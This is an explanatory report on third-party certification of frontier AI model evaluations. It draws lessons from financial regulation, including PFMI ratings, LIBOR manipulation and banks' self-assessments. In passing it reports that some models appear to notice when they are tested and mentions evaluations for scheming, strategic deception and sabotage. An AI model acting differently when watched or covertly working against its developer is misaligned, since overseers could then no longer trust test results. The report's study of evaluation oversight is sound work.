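# Third-Party Certification of Frontier Model Evaluations and Resistance to Gaming by Developers

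## What does it mean to certify a frontier model evaluation?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable of its time. Developers, the companies that build these models, run evaluations before release. These are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. Many developers use them to check whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a published level of dangerous ability at which they have said they will add safeguards or hold the model back. The same company usually writes the test, runs it and interprets the score. Under third-party certification, an outside body, called a certifier, would examine the test and formally state that it meets published requirements.

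### From a list of questions to a safety claim

In biology, for example, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes tests that target a "bottleneck." Experts identify an ability that someone would need to develop a biological weapon, and the developer questions the model about the laboratory protocols that require that ability.

Suppose a developer writes 100 such questions as the evaluation's tasks (the figures here are hypothetical). The developer then has to decide how much effort to put into elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. The model answers 42 questions correctly with a plain prompt and one attempt at each, and 57 with a search tool, several attempts and a prompt that somebody has spent a week on. Scoring takes judgment, because an answer about a protocol can be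 half right, and someone has to write the rubric that settles such cases. The developer also needs a threshold on the test itself. It chooses a score of 50 to represent its capability threshold, which is only a description in words, something like "gives substantial help to a person building a biological weapon". Finally, the developer uses the score of 42 to conclude that "this model cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development", to borrow the Forum's sample wording.

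The last step is the largest inference, going from 42 correct answers on 100 questions to a conclusion about what people might do in a laboratory with the model's help. The Forum lists several ways this inference can fail. Questions about pathogens may measure general knowledge of microbiology. A test may cover facts but omit planning over many steps, or assume a user with one particular level of skill. Small changes in wording can shift a score, and so can the "temperature" setting, which controls how random the model's answers are.

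### What the certifier would put its name to

Checking such a test is a different job from running it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe an audit as a systematic examination, by a qualified party, of an organisation's records, technology and claims, to determine whether its statements are accurate or whether it meets the standards that apply to it. In the biology example, an auditor would obtain the questions, logs and rubric, then check whether the 42 is accurate and supports the conclusion. While an audit can end in a long report full of qualifications, certification ends in a formal statement that the test meets stated requirements, which a buyer or regulator can use without repeating the work.

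In accreditation, a recognised body confirms that the certifier is competent and independent enough to certify. For frontier AI this is still mostly a proposal. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme for auditors and, above it, an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. They model this body on the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the US.

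A certifier could certify the model, the developer's safety practices or the evaluation. Most people would presumably like a statement that the model is safe, but that is the hardest to support. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that a finding should hold only for a defined version, in stated uses and conditions, and should never extend to a developer, a model family or a brand. For example, if one customer uses a model to screen job applicants and another uses the same model to draft emails, only the first use may need an outside check.

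A statement about safety practices would cover the whole company, including its security, its internal use of unreleased models, and how it makes release decisions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is an early example. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, assessed companies rather than individual releases. Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI.

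Certification here applies to the evaluation itself. The nearest existing practice is what the Frontier Model Forum calls "confirmation", which comes in three forms. In replication, the assessor reruns the developer's test with the same prompts and scoring, usually where a result is surprising or close to a threshold. In a methodology review, the assessor studies the test's design without rerunning it and judges whether it measures the ability it is meant to measure. In a holistic review, the assessor follows the reasoning from the results to the release decision. A certifier would probably need all three, because each can miss problems. Replication would reproduce a score even if the test asked the wrong questions, a methodology review cannot catch a bug in the scoring code, and a holistic review relies on documents that describe the intended test, which may differ from the one that was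 run. The Forum describes these forms as emerging practice among its members and says that no technical standards exist yet.

A certificate for an evaluation is therefore a much smaller claim than "this model is safe". If the developer elicits thoroughly and the model scores 57, the test deserves its certificate even though the model has crossed the line. A harmless model may also have been given a worthless test. Even a low score on a sound test is evidence mainly about the conditions in which the test was run. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is very hard to make sure that results hold outside the specific settings of the test. Some models now appear to notice when they are being tested, and Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has warned that developers are losing the ability to evaluate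 models that believe nobody is watching. Conrad Stosz of the research nonprofit Transluce still counts evaluation results among the best evidence the industry has. A certifier could add confidence that the developer measured what it claims to have measured.

### Rules and principles

A certifier needs requirements to certify against, and these can be more or less specific. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) illustrate the difference between rules and principles with speed limits on a motorway. A rule would forbid driving faster than 70 miles per hour, while a principle would require driving at a reasonable speed. Whoever writes the rule decides in advance what counts as compliance, and an officer can check it with a speed camera. Under the principle, drivers have to work out what speed is reasonable in the circumstances, and an officer has to judge case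 by case whether they got it right.

A principle for frontier models might require developers to use adequate methods to test their systems. A detailed rule would specify which tests to run, when, and by what protocol. Schuett and colleagues stress that principles and detailed rules are ends of a spectrum, and that different requirements in one regime can sit at different points on it.

Rules give firms certainty and are cheaper to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage firms to tick boxes and look for loopholes. The paper cites Volkswagen's diesel emissions scandal as an example. Principles last longer and leave the details to people with expertise, but they make compliance harder to verify, give the regulator more room for arbitrary decisions, and can make it unclear who is responsible when things go wrong.

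For model evaluations, the paper favors principles over rules, at least at first. It describes the science of evaluation as closer to an art, with no settled best practice. Elicitation is the clearest example. It can greatly change a measured capability, the best technique differs from model to model, and the developer's own staff are most likely to know it. A regulator who wrote an elicitation protocol into law would probably write a poor one, and it would soon be obsolete. According to the paper, requirements will probably become more rule-like as practice settles.

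The paper acknowledges a difficulty with this argument. It assumes that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, and under its own framework, such firms should face either specific rules or considerable oversight of how they apply the principles. Schuett and colleagues choose oversight, and recommend that regulators and third parties watch compliance closely. Without an outside checker, their reasoning would favour rules. They also assume that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practice is adequate than at writing detailed rules. That seems plausible for a well-staffed government institute, but less obvious for a new certifier in a field that, by one estimate given to NPR, consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

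Several evaluators have since voluntarily adopted AEF-1, an early, rule-like standard of "minimum operating conditions" with questions about access, time and conflicts of interest. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

### Who evaluates frontier models at the end of 2026

Developers do most of the testing. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, also test models before release. Brundage and colleagues report that these bodies have found safety problems that developers then fixed. There is also a small group of private evaluators. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI named both government bodies, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as outside testers. It said that assessors had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final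 candidates. Apollo specialises in "scheming", in which a model covertly works against its developer. According to Apollo's *Scheming research*, it examined GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage in July 2026.

Most of this work is not certification, even in an early form. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes independent laboratory work as open-ended. Outside teams apply their own methods, and their findings supplement the tests that OpenAI runs under its own safety framework. This provides a second opinion about the model but does not examine the developer's own tests.

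The terms of third-party evaluations have favoured developers. Brundage and colleagues found in December 2025 that most evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user, that contracts were bespoke and confidential, and that developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that used non-public information. Kalkar and colleagues similarly wrote in November 2026 that frontier companies largely control what gets assessed, who does it, who pays, what the public sees and how the results are interpreted. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, disclosed that it had agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before release and reduced the scope of its work to fit, but got only four days.

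When a model is evaluated also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that until recently outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release, but some of the worst risks may arise months earlier, when the company is already using the model internally.

Outside evaluators have gained more access since the autumn, after Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September to embed them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), from October, reports that a METR team now has employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the team has six members. The team cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and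 practices but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute.

OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering four evaluators: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes access with a defined scope and a right to explain the limits of the work publicly. The blogger Mowshowitz thinks the partners are well chosen but argues that the deals fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

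Two of these engagements come close to checking a developer's own evaluation. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, which probe whether a model behaves as its developer intends. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. SecureBio's review is about as close as current practice gets to the 100 questions above, and it falls in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers, where the evaluator needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider better terms after the review. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising the whole activity this way, with the developer stating its safety claims and the evaluator trying to verify or falsify them.

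Developers still choose their own evaluators, and the evaluations are voluntary. NPR found no law that mandates third-party evaluation, although Kalkar and colleagues note that Illinois has passed a law requiring annual outside audits starting in 2028.

### Two directions of gaming

Gaming a test means improving the result without improving what the test is meant to measure. Developers compare their models on public benchmarks, which are shared sets of questions, and they want high scores because these help sell the product. A familiar problem with these benchmarks is contamination, in which test questions leak into the training data and make the model look more capable than it is.

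A developer benefits from a low score on a dangerous-capability test because it can then release the model without the extra safeguards required above the threshold. If the same 100 questions were a public benchmark, the developer would advertise the score of 57, and a sceptic would wonder whether all those attempts and the week of work on the prompt had made the model look better than it was. On the weapons test, the developer would prefer the score of 42, and the sceptic would have to ask why nobody spent a week on the prompt. Schuett and colleagues establish that elicitation can raise measured capability, from which one can readily infer that a developer might benefit from doing less of it.

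A reviewer used to benchmarks could easily miss this. Heavy tuning is suspicious on a leaderboard but close to obligatory on a weapons test, and a search for leaked answers would not reveal any problem with the 42. The certifier has to work out for each test whether the developer wants a high or low score, because this can vary even within a single safety report. A developer hopes for a low score on weapons knowledge, for example, and a high one on how often its safeguards block dangerous requests.

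Developers have reasons to want accurate scores. A company that underrates its own model may release something that causes a public disaster, and it will carry much of the blame. But a score can be too low without bad faith. A rushed team, or an outside evaluator with four business days, will also fail to draw out everything a model can do, and the resulting underestimate suits the developer.

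## How do financial regulators score firms against principles?

Financial regulators were scoring firms against principles well before anyone tested a frontier model for dangerous abilities. One of their most developed methods applies to financial market infrastructures, the systems banks and investors use to pay each other and settle trades. Payment systems move money between banks. Central securities depositories record who owns which shares and bonds, and securities settlement systems transfer ownership after a sale. Central counterparties stand between buyer and seller, so that if one defaults, the other still gets paid. Trade repositories keep databases of derivatives trades.

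When one of these systems stops, there is often no substitute. In April 2012 two international bodies published 24 principles for running them, the Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures (PFMI). The bodies were the Committee on Payment and Settlement Systems (CPSS), a central bankers' committee that later became the CPMI, and the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together securities regulators. That December, CPSS-IOSCO's *Principles for financial market infrastructures: disclosure framework and assessment methodology* (2012) set out the scoring method. Bank supervisors later wrote similar principles, known as BCBS 239, for banks' risk data.

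### From a principle to a rating

Each PFMI principle states a required outcome in a few sentences. Key considerations then set more specific expectations, and the methodology adds questions for the assessor to ask about each one. Principle 17, for example, requires an infrastructure to identify plausible sources of operational failure, limit their impact and aim for timely recovery. One of its key considerations is that critical computer systems should be able to resume work within two hours of a disruption. That is close to a rule, so the PFMI covers much of the spectrum from principles to rules that Schuett and colleagues describe.

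An assessment has six steps. Suppose an assessor is examining a payment system with a backup data centre. The assessor first decides which company, which of its services and which of the 24 principles the assessment will cover. This choice matters because a firm with one weak service would benefit from leaving it out. Next, the assessor gathers facts on each key consideration from rule books, internal documents and interviews. These facts include the log of the last recovery exercise, in which the systems took five hours to come back.

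The assessor then draws key conclusions about what the firm does under the principle, where it falls short, and how much each shortfall matters. Five hours instead of two might be a minor gap or an "issue of concern", and some concerns are more urgent than others. In the fourth step, the assessor turns these conclusions into a rating. In the fifth, the assessor sets a time frame for fixing each concern, and in the sixth, writes a report with the evidence, ratings and recommended actions.

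| Rating | What the assessor has found |
|---|---|
| Observed | At most minor gaps, which the firm can handle in the normal course of business |
| Broadly observed | One or more concerns that the firm should fix by a set date |
| Partly observed | One or more concerns that could become serious unless the firm deals with them promptly |
| Not observed | One or more serious concerns that call for immediate action |
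| Not applicable | The principle does not fit this type of infrastructure |

The scale measures how urgently a firm needs to fix any gaps. A firm with a dozen minor gaps would get the top rating, "observed", as would a firm with none.

Several of the method's rules make the ratings harder to game. Normally the most serious concern sets the rating for the whole principle. The payment system might have good physical security and spare capacity, but if its slow recovery could become serious, it still gets "partly observed" on Principle 17. If the rating were an average, the firm could offset a dangerous weakness by improving things that were already fine.

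Planned improvements do not count either, because the rating reflects what the firm does now. If the firm expects to open a faster data centre next spring, the assessor can mention it in the report but not credit it in the rating. If the firm refuses to hand over the log of its recovery exercise, the assessor may treat the missing information as evidence of a concern. Otherwise, firms would have an incentive to withhold bad results.

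Each principle also keeps its own rating, with no overall score, so a reader can see where the problem is. The committees do something similar when they assess whether a country's rules match the PFMI. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *CPMI/IOSCO assesses that the UK has implemented the PFMI but recommends improvements* (2026), the UK framework for securities depositories and settlement systems that could offer banking-type services was consistent with 15 principles, broadly consistent with five, and not consistent with Principle 10, which concerns physical deliveries. An average of these ratings would look close to perfect and hide the failure on Principle 10.

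The weak point is probably the judgment of severity. If the worst concern determines the rating, a firm that wants a better rating will argue that its worst concern is less severe. There is no formula for deciding whether a five-hour recovery "could become serious" or merely needs fixing by a set date, yet that judgment changes the rating by a full grade. An assessor who has examined many payment systems can at least compare them, while the firm's own staff have mostly seen only one.

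CPSS-IOSCO wrote the methodology mainly for external assessors, especially the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. National authorities can also use it as a baseline for assessing the infrastructures they supervise. The infrastructures themselves use the disclosure framework to describe publicly how they meet the principles. After a consultation, the committees revised the framework to mirror the assessment methodology more closely and combined the two in one document. A firm can therefore answer an assessor's questions about itself and rate its answers on the assessor's scale.

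### Visa Europe's self-assessment

The Bank of England requires Visa Europe, which operates the Visa card network in 38 countries, to assess itself every year against the Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures (PFMI). The Bank has overseen Visa Europe since 2015, when the UK Treasury recognised it as a payment system. Visa Europe submitted its latest assessment in November 2025 and published a version of it as *Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures* (2025).

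Subject experts from Visa Europe's "first line of defence", the people who run the business and own its risks, wrote the answers in the self-assessment. The risk and legal departments, which form the second line, gave guidance and challenged the drafts. A member of the European leadership team reviewed each principle. The interim chief risk officer, the general counsel and the company's Europe Risk Committee then approved the document. Visa Europe names no outside reviewer and does not list internal audit, usually the third line of defence, among the reviewers.

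Visa Europe set aside seven of the 24 principles as not applicable, including one on the margin that central counterparties collect from traders and one on the data that trade repositories publish. These exclusions look uncontroversial, because they cover things a card network does not do. The company rated itself "observed" on the other 17, including Principle 21 on efficiency and effectiveness, Principle 22 on communication standards, and Principle 23 on the disclosure of rules and fees.

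Some of Visa Europe's earlier ratings were worse. It publishes its past ratings alongside the current ones, except for 2020, when it reported only major changes because of the pandemic.

| Year | Observed | Broadly observed | Partly observed | Not observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 2021 | 15 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2022 to 2025 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The "partly observed" rating in 2019 was for operational risk, which is central to a company that processes card payments. Visa Europe raised it to "broadly observed" in 2021 and "observed" in 2022. So the company has been willing to publish a poor mark for itself on something important. The later ratings are harder to interpret. Seventeen out of seventeen for four years running could mean that the firm fixed its problems under supervision or that it learned to mark itself generously.

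The reasons behind the ratings help somewhat. Principle 7 requires an infrastructure to hold enough liquid money to keep settling payments under stress, including the default of "the participant and its affiliates" that would leave the largest shortfall. Visa Europe writes that it could complete same-day settlement even if the member with the largest forecast net debt failed to pay. It says it keeps the money in bank deposits and highly rated money market funds, and it describes how it runs stress tests. This answer is specific, but it does not mention the member's affiliates, and an outside assessor would presumably ask whether the figure includes them. The full submission to the Bank may include this information, but the public has only a few paragraphs on each principle.

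Visa Europe also states that the self-assessment is "not intended to test the effectiveness" of its policies, procedures and controls. It leaves that to its risk and internal audit functions, and to outside parties where required. Under Principle 21, for instance, it cites a corporate scorecard, a set of risk indicators, internal audit and several external control assessments, but gives none of their results. The "observed" rating here therefore shows that the company has ways to check whether its controls work. For the hypothetical payment system, this kind of exercise could establish that the firm has a recovery plan and rehearses it every year, without revealing that the last rehearsal took five hours.

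The same thing could easily happen with the 100-question biology test. A developer could truthfully report that it has an elicitation procedure, a scoring rubric and a review committee, and rate itself "observed" on all three. The reader still wouldn't know whether anyone had followed the elicitation procedure before the model scored 42.

The rules against gaming are also much less effective when a firm assesses itself. The firm has nobody to withhold information from, and the most serious concern can set the rating only if somebody in the firm identifies it and calls it serious. The people best placed to do so often run the activity. The Bank of England can ask for more evidence and reach a different view.

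### LIBOR and the benchmark principles

A frontier model evaluation produces a number in which the firm has a stake, as a bank's internal risk model does. On this point the closer parallel to an evaluation is a financial benchmark. This is a published figure, such as an interest rate or a share index, that contracts use to work out who owes what. (It is unrelated to the benchmarks on which developers compare AI models.)

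The most notorious benchmark is LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, which represented what it cost a large bank to borrow from other banks without collateral. Each working day, every bank on a panel submitted an estimate of the rate it would have to pay. The compiler discarded the highest and lowest quarter of the estimates and averaged the rest. Mortgages, company loans and an enormous volume of derivatives used that average.

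The banks on the panel also traded those derivatives. A trader who stood to gain from a higher or lower rate could ask the colleague who submitted the bank's estimate to adjust it. Suppose a panel has 16 banks and LIBOR is the average of the middle eight estimates. If one of those eight banks raises its estimate by 0.04 percentage points and stays in the middle group, LIBOR rises by 0.005 percentage points. On $10 billion of three-month contracts, that is worth $125,000. The change is tiny, nobody could check the estimate exactly, and a bank could do it again whenever its traders stood to gain.

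During the financial crisis, some banks also submitted estimates of their borrowing costs that were too low, because a high cost suggested that other banks did not trust them. Developers have a similar incentive on dangerous-capability tests. In both cases, an interested party supplies a figure that rests on judgment, and a low number is reassuring. The UK regulator fined Barclays £59.5 million in June 2012 and UBS £160 million that December. Its US counterpart ordered Barclays to pay $200 million and UBS to pay $700 million.

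IOSCO responded with 19 principles for administrators, the organisations that run benchmarks. Its *Principles for Financial Benchmarks* (2013) traces the problem to conflicts of interest, which can do more damage where a benchmark relies on expert judgment. It adds that vague methods make it harder for outsiders to judge a benchmark's credibility, and that low transparency combined with weak internal controls can create opportunities for "gaming".

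Several of the principles deal with how the administrator produces the number:

- The data should be sufficient to represent the market accurately, and an active market with real transactions between independent parties should anchor them. Expert judgment generally comes last in the order of inputs.
- The administrator should publish its method in enough detail for users to assess it, including the benchmark's limitations. It should explain any material change and have a procedure for consulting users.
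- With each figure, it should briefly explain how far it relied on judgment.
- It should not reward the staff who determine the benchmark, directly or indirectly, for its level.
- It should keep records for five years, including who was involved and how they used judgment.

Almost all of these requirements would make sense for a model evaluation. A developer could publish its scoring method, explain changes to it, and avoid paying its testers a bonus when a model stays below the threshold. The exception is the requirement for real transactions. The Bank of England calculates SONIA, LIBOR's successor in sterling markets, from actual overnight loans, and describes it as firmly embedded as the primary sterling benchmark (Bank of England, 2025). A weapons test has no such record because it is meant to find out what a model could do before anyone does it, so a certifier would have to rely more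 on judgment than IOSCO prefers.

IOSCO made some concessions on judgment and conflicts of interest. Some of the firms it consulted objected to keeping "front office" staff, who trade and deal with clients, away from benchmark submissions. They argued that small firms could not separate their staff and that valuable market information might be lost. IOSCO still thought that front office involvement increased the incentive to manipulate benchmarks, but it decided to discourage the practice rather than forbid it. The staff with the strongest reason to manipulate a benchmark may therefore still contribute to it, provided that the administrator is satisfied with the internal oversight.

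### Statements of compliance and outside assurance

The benchmark principles are recommendations, and in 2013 most of IOSCO's members did not regulate benchmark administrators. IOSCO therefore relied largely on disclosure. Each administrator should state publicly each year how far it complies and, where it departs from a principle, explain why it still meets that principle's objective. An administrator can apply the principles "proportionately", meaning less strictly for a small or low-risk benchmark.

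A 2015 IOSCO review found significant but mixed progress in implementing the principles. The reviewers could not find a published statement of compliance for just under half of the administrators in the sample. Around half said they had applied the principles proportionately, though their statements did not always make clear to what extent. When IOSCO surveyed administrators in early 2016, most of the 29 that responded wanted more guidance on what a statement should contain. Some feared having to disclose confidential information in it.

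IOSCO (2016) published the guidance that December. It does not impose a four-grade scale like the PFMI's. An administrator that gives itself a rating, such as "full compliance", should explain the rating and support it with evidence. For each principle it falls short on, it should explain why. IOSCO also expects administrators to explain how they know that their processes "actually have the intended results", for instance through testing or user feedback. Visa Europe left this question to others in its self-assessment. An administrator should also disclose whether it has had an audit or compliance review and summarize the findings where appropriate, but it does not have to publish the audit.

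IOSCO lets the auditor be internal or external, and calls for an external one where the conflicts of interest justify it. Similar-sounding statements can therefore rest on very different checks. CanDeal DNA's *DNA IOSCO Principles Analysis and Assessment Report* (2026) includes an "Independent Compliance Review" of the pricing company's self-attestation. The reviewer was CanDeal Group's risk and compliance office, which is presumably separate from the staff who produce the prices but part of the same group. S&P Dow Jones Indices (2025) publishes an annual statement by its management with the results of a review by an outside accounting firm.

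The Bank of England's *SONIA Statement of compliance with the IOSCO principles for Financial Benchmarks* (2021) has a more helpful format. For each group of principles, it sets out the Bank's self-assessment and the procedures the accounting firm EY used to evaluate it. EY's assurance report is at the end, so a reader can see both what the auditor did and what it concluded. Of the formats described here, this is probably the best for a developer's self-assessment, because a certifier's signature would mean little without a description of the work behind it.

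Outside assurance also varies in what it covers. FTSE Russell's *Independent Reasonable Assurance Report* (2025) covers whether the company had suitably designed its controls as of 21 January 2025. "Reasonable assurance" is auditors' term for high but not absolute confidence. A report on design assesses whether the controls would achieve their purpose if people followed them, but does not establish whether people did follow them.

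Auditors can go further and test whether controls worked over a period. EY did this for ICE Benchmark Administration, which took over LIBOR in 2014 and now runs benchmarks for interest rate swaps, gold and silver. According to the company's *Statement of Compliance with the UK Benchmarks Regulation*, EY concluded that the controls were suitably designed and that those it tested had operated effectively enough throughout 2024 to give "reasonable, but not absolute" assurance. EY gave this opinion under UK law rather than the IOSCO principles.

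For the biology test, a report on design would cover whether the rubric and the elicitation procedure were good. To test their operation, the certifier would check a sample of the model's answers to see whether the graders had followed the rubric. It would also check the logs for the attempts and search tools that the procedure called for. Testing operation would take longer and require more access than reviewing the design, but only the operational test could reveal that a developer had an excellent procedure and didn't use it.

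An auditor can also check whether the administrator followed its own published method. EY's *Third Party Release Letter* accompanies a report on ICE Benchmark Administration covering all of 2025. The report examines the company's statement of compliance with the IOSCO principles and its adherence to its published methodologies. Both checks are necessary because a company that faithfully followed a poor method could pass a check of adherence alone. EY prepared the report on the company's instructions, addressed it to the company's directors, and gives copies to outsiders at the company's request.

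## How accurate are firms' assessments of themselves?

The longest record of firms rating themselves against principles comes from BCBS 239, the principles for banks' risk data. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes international standards for bank regulation, published them in January 2013. During the financial crisis, many large banks had been unable to add up their risks quickly. A bank might have lent to the same company through a dozen subsidiaries with incompatible computer systems, so nobody could say how much the bank would lose if that company failed.

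Eleven of the principles apply to the banks and cover governance, computer systems, the collection of risk data, and reports to managers. The committee gave the world's most systemically important banks until January 2016 to comply and asked them to rate their own progress in the meantime.

### Thirty banks rate their own risk data

The first questionnaire, in 2013, covered 87 detailed requirements. According to the Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2013), 10 of the 30 banks said they would miss the deadline.

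The 2014 questionnaire had only 35 questions: one on each principle, 21 on specific requirements and three on large computer projects. Banks rated themselves from 1 to 4. A 1 meant the bank had not implemented the principle, a 2 that it needed to take significant action, a 3 that only minor work remained, and a 4 that it complied fully. A bank that rated itself below 4 on any requirement was supposed to rate itself below 4 on the principle too. Each bank also predicted when it would fully comply with each principle.

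The banks rated themselves fairly modestly. Based on figures in the Basel Committee's second report (2015), their average rating across the 11 principles was 2.81 in 2013 and 2.85 in 2014. No bank claimed full compliance on computer systems in either year. In 2014, half of the banks rated themselves 2 on data accuracy, and 16 lowered their rating on at least one principle. Some of those 16 had fallen behind on computer projects, and several said they now better understood how much the principles covered.

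National supervisors discussed the answers with the banks and found the ratings "generally credible". That is a fairly good result for self-assessment, but the committee had not asked the supervisors to validate the ratings or check whether some banks had rated themselves more strictly than others.

The Basel Committee did suspect overstatement in one area. Banks tended to rate their risk reports more highly than the data that went into them. Seven banks, for example, claimed full compliance on the comprehensiveness of their reports but not on the completeness of their data. The committee questioned how reliable such reports could be. This kind of overstatement is easy to spot because the two ratings are hard to reconcile, and a certifier could look for similar mismatches in a developer's self-assessment. If a developer gave itself full marks for its conclusion about biological weapons but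 lower marks for elicitation, it would need to explain the difference.

### The forecasts were much worse than the ratings

In 2014, 16 of the 30 banks expected to comply with every principle by January 2016. Only one did, according to the Basel Committee's fourth report (2017).

In 2014, 10 of the 15 banks that rated themselves 2 on data accuracy still expected to meet the deadline, which was little more than a year away. The committee called such dates potentially "overly ambitious". The banks may also have been less optimistic when not talking to regulators. The Risk.net article *Big banks expect to miss Basel risk data deadline* reports a survey by the data company Markit in which only about five of 29 banks (17%) expected to be on time. The two groups may have included different banks, so this comparison is only suggestive.

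Supervisors rated the banks from the 2017 report onward. The table shows how many banks fully complied at each stage and how many were expected to comply later.

| Period assessed | Who gave the ratings | Banks | Fully compliant | Expected to comply fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Banks | 30 | 0 | 20 by January 2016 |
| 2014 | Banks | 30 | 0 | 16 by January 2016 |
| 2016 | Supervisors | 30 | 1 | 26 by the end of 2018 |
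| 2017 | Supervisors | 30 | 3 | Many dates slipped |
| End of 2018 | Supervisors | 34 | 0 | 29 by the end of 2021 |
| June 2022 | Supervisors | 31 | 2 | No forecast |

The forecast of 26 comes from Investment Executive's account of the 2017 report. It counts one bank that already complied, another that was close, and 24 that were due to comply by the end of 2018. The Basel Committee (2018) found that most banks had made, at best, marginal progress during 2017. Its sixth report (2020) found that no bank complied fully at the end of 2018. According to that report, 29 of 34 banks were expected to comply fully by the end of 2021. The seventh report (2023) found that two of 31 banks complied fully six months after that date.

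So the forecasts stayed far too optimistic after supervisors took over the ratings. Everyone seems to have underestimated how long it takes to replace a large bank's computer systems, where each project depends on several others. This supports the PFMI method's rule that ratings should give no credit for planned improvements. It is also a reason to be wary when a developer promises to have a safeguard ready by the time its model needs it.

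The drop from three fully compliant banks to none does not necessarily mean that the banks got worse, because average ratings rose on every principle over the same period. The Basel Committee attributes the downgrades partly to deeper analysis and to the wider scope of the banks' projects. Supervisors had also begun to run "fire drills", in which a bank must produce risk data at short notice. Some average ratings then fell between 2019 and 2022, and one bank dropped to the lowest grade on governance. The Basel Committee says that more intrusive inspections and weaknesses exposed by the pandemic might explain some of the changes.

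Any rating therefore depends partly on how closely the rater looks. The overall average was 3.14 in 2019 and 3.17 in 2022, according to PwC's *BCBS 239 Progress Report*, compared with the banks' own average of 2.85 in 2014. But the banks had several years to improve in between, so the difference does not show that they had rated themselves too harshly. Testing that would require a bank and a supervisor to rate the same systems at the same time, and the published reports do not include such paired ratings.

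### Countries' reports on their own rules

Monitoring of the PFMI, the principles for payment and settlement systems, has three levels and separates self-reports from outside checks more clearly. At Level 1, each jurisdiction reports whether it has adopted rules to implement the principles. At Level 2, outside assessors examine whether those rules are complete and consistent with the principles. Level 3 covers what happens in practice at the infrastructures.

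The Level 1 scale runs from 1, where a jurisdiction has not published even a draft of a measure it needs, to 4, where the rules are in force. The CPMI's online tracker covers 28 jurisdictions, and nearly all the ratings are 4. Argentina gives itself some 3s, and the United States reports a split rating of 1 and 4 for trade repositories.

These self-ratings are probably accurate, because anyone can look up whether a country has published a rule. But they aren't very informative, because a country can truthfully give itself a 4 while its rules omit part of what the principles require.

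The tracker, for example, gives the UK a 4 for payment systems and assigns its securities depositories the EU's rating, also a 4. But the 2026 assessment described earlier found the UK's own framework inconsistent with the principle on physical deliveries. The EU rating presumably dates from before Brexit, so this isn't a clean before-and-after comparison. Still, the outside assessment found a gap that the Level 1 question could not have revealed.

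A Level 3 assessment can find problems even where the rules are fine. In 2022, the CPMI and IOSCO published a Level 3 assessment of cyber resilience at 37 infrastructures. They raised a serious concern that a small number did not fully meet expectations for plans to recover from a cyberattack within two hours. The hypothetical payment system that took five hours to recover would have the same kind of problem, even if its country had adopted every PFMI principle into law and received a Level 1 rating of 4. Similarly, a developer that reports only that it has an elicitation procedure is giving a Level 1 answer.

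### Do high scores go with sound banks?

Even an accurate rating is of limited use if the principles have little to do with safety. Economists have tested whether compliance with the Basel Core Principles, the Basel Committee's standards for national bank supervision, is related to bank safety. The ratings in these studies come mostly from the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, so the studies test the value of scoring against principles rather than the honesty of self-ratings.

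Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache (2010), in *Basel Core Principles and Bank Soundness*, used data on more than 3,000 banks in 86 countries. They measured each bank's soundness with a Z-score, which estimates how far its profits would have to fall before it ran out of capital:

Z = (equity as a share of assets + return on assets) ÷ standard deviation of return on assets

Suppose a bank's equity is 8% of its assets, and its return on assets averages 1% with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. Its Z-score is (8 + 1) / 1.5, or 6, which means its return would have to fall six standard deviations below average to wipe out its equity.

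The study found no robust relationship between countries' compliance and their banks' Z-scores, either for overall compliance or for the individual components. It also found none between compliance and the soundness of a country's banking system as a whole. If good supervision made banks sounder, banks in countries with higher compliance should have had higher Z-scores.

Other studies are more encouraging. Richard Podpiera (2004), in *Does Compliance with Basel Core Principles Bring Any Measurable Benefits?*, compared 65 countries and found that higher compliance went with fewer bad loans. Demirgüç-Kunt, Detragiache and Thierry Tressel (2008), in *Banking on the Principles*, found that banks were sounder in countries that complied well with the principles on information, which require banks to report their finances regularly and accurately. They measured soundness mainly by Moody's financial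 strength ratings.

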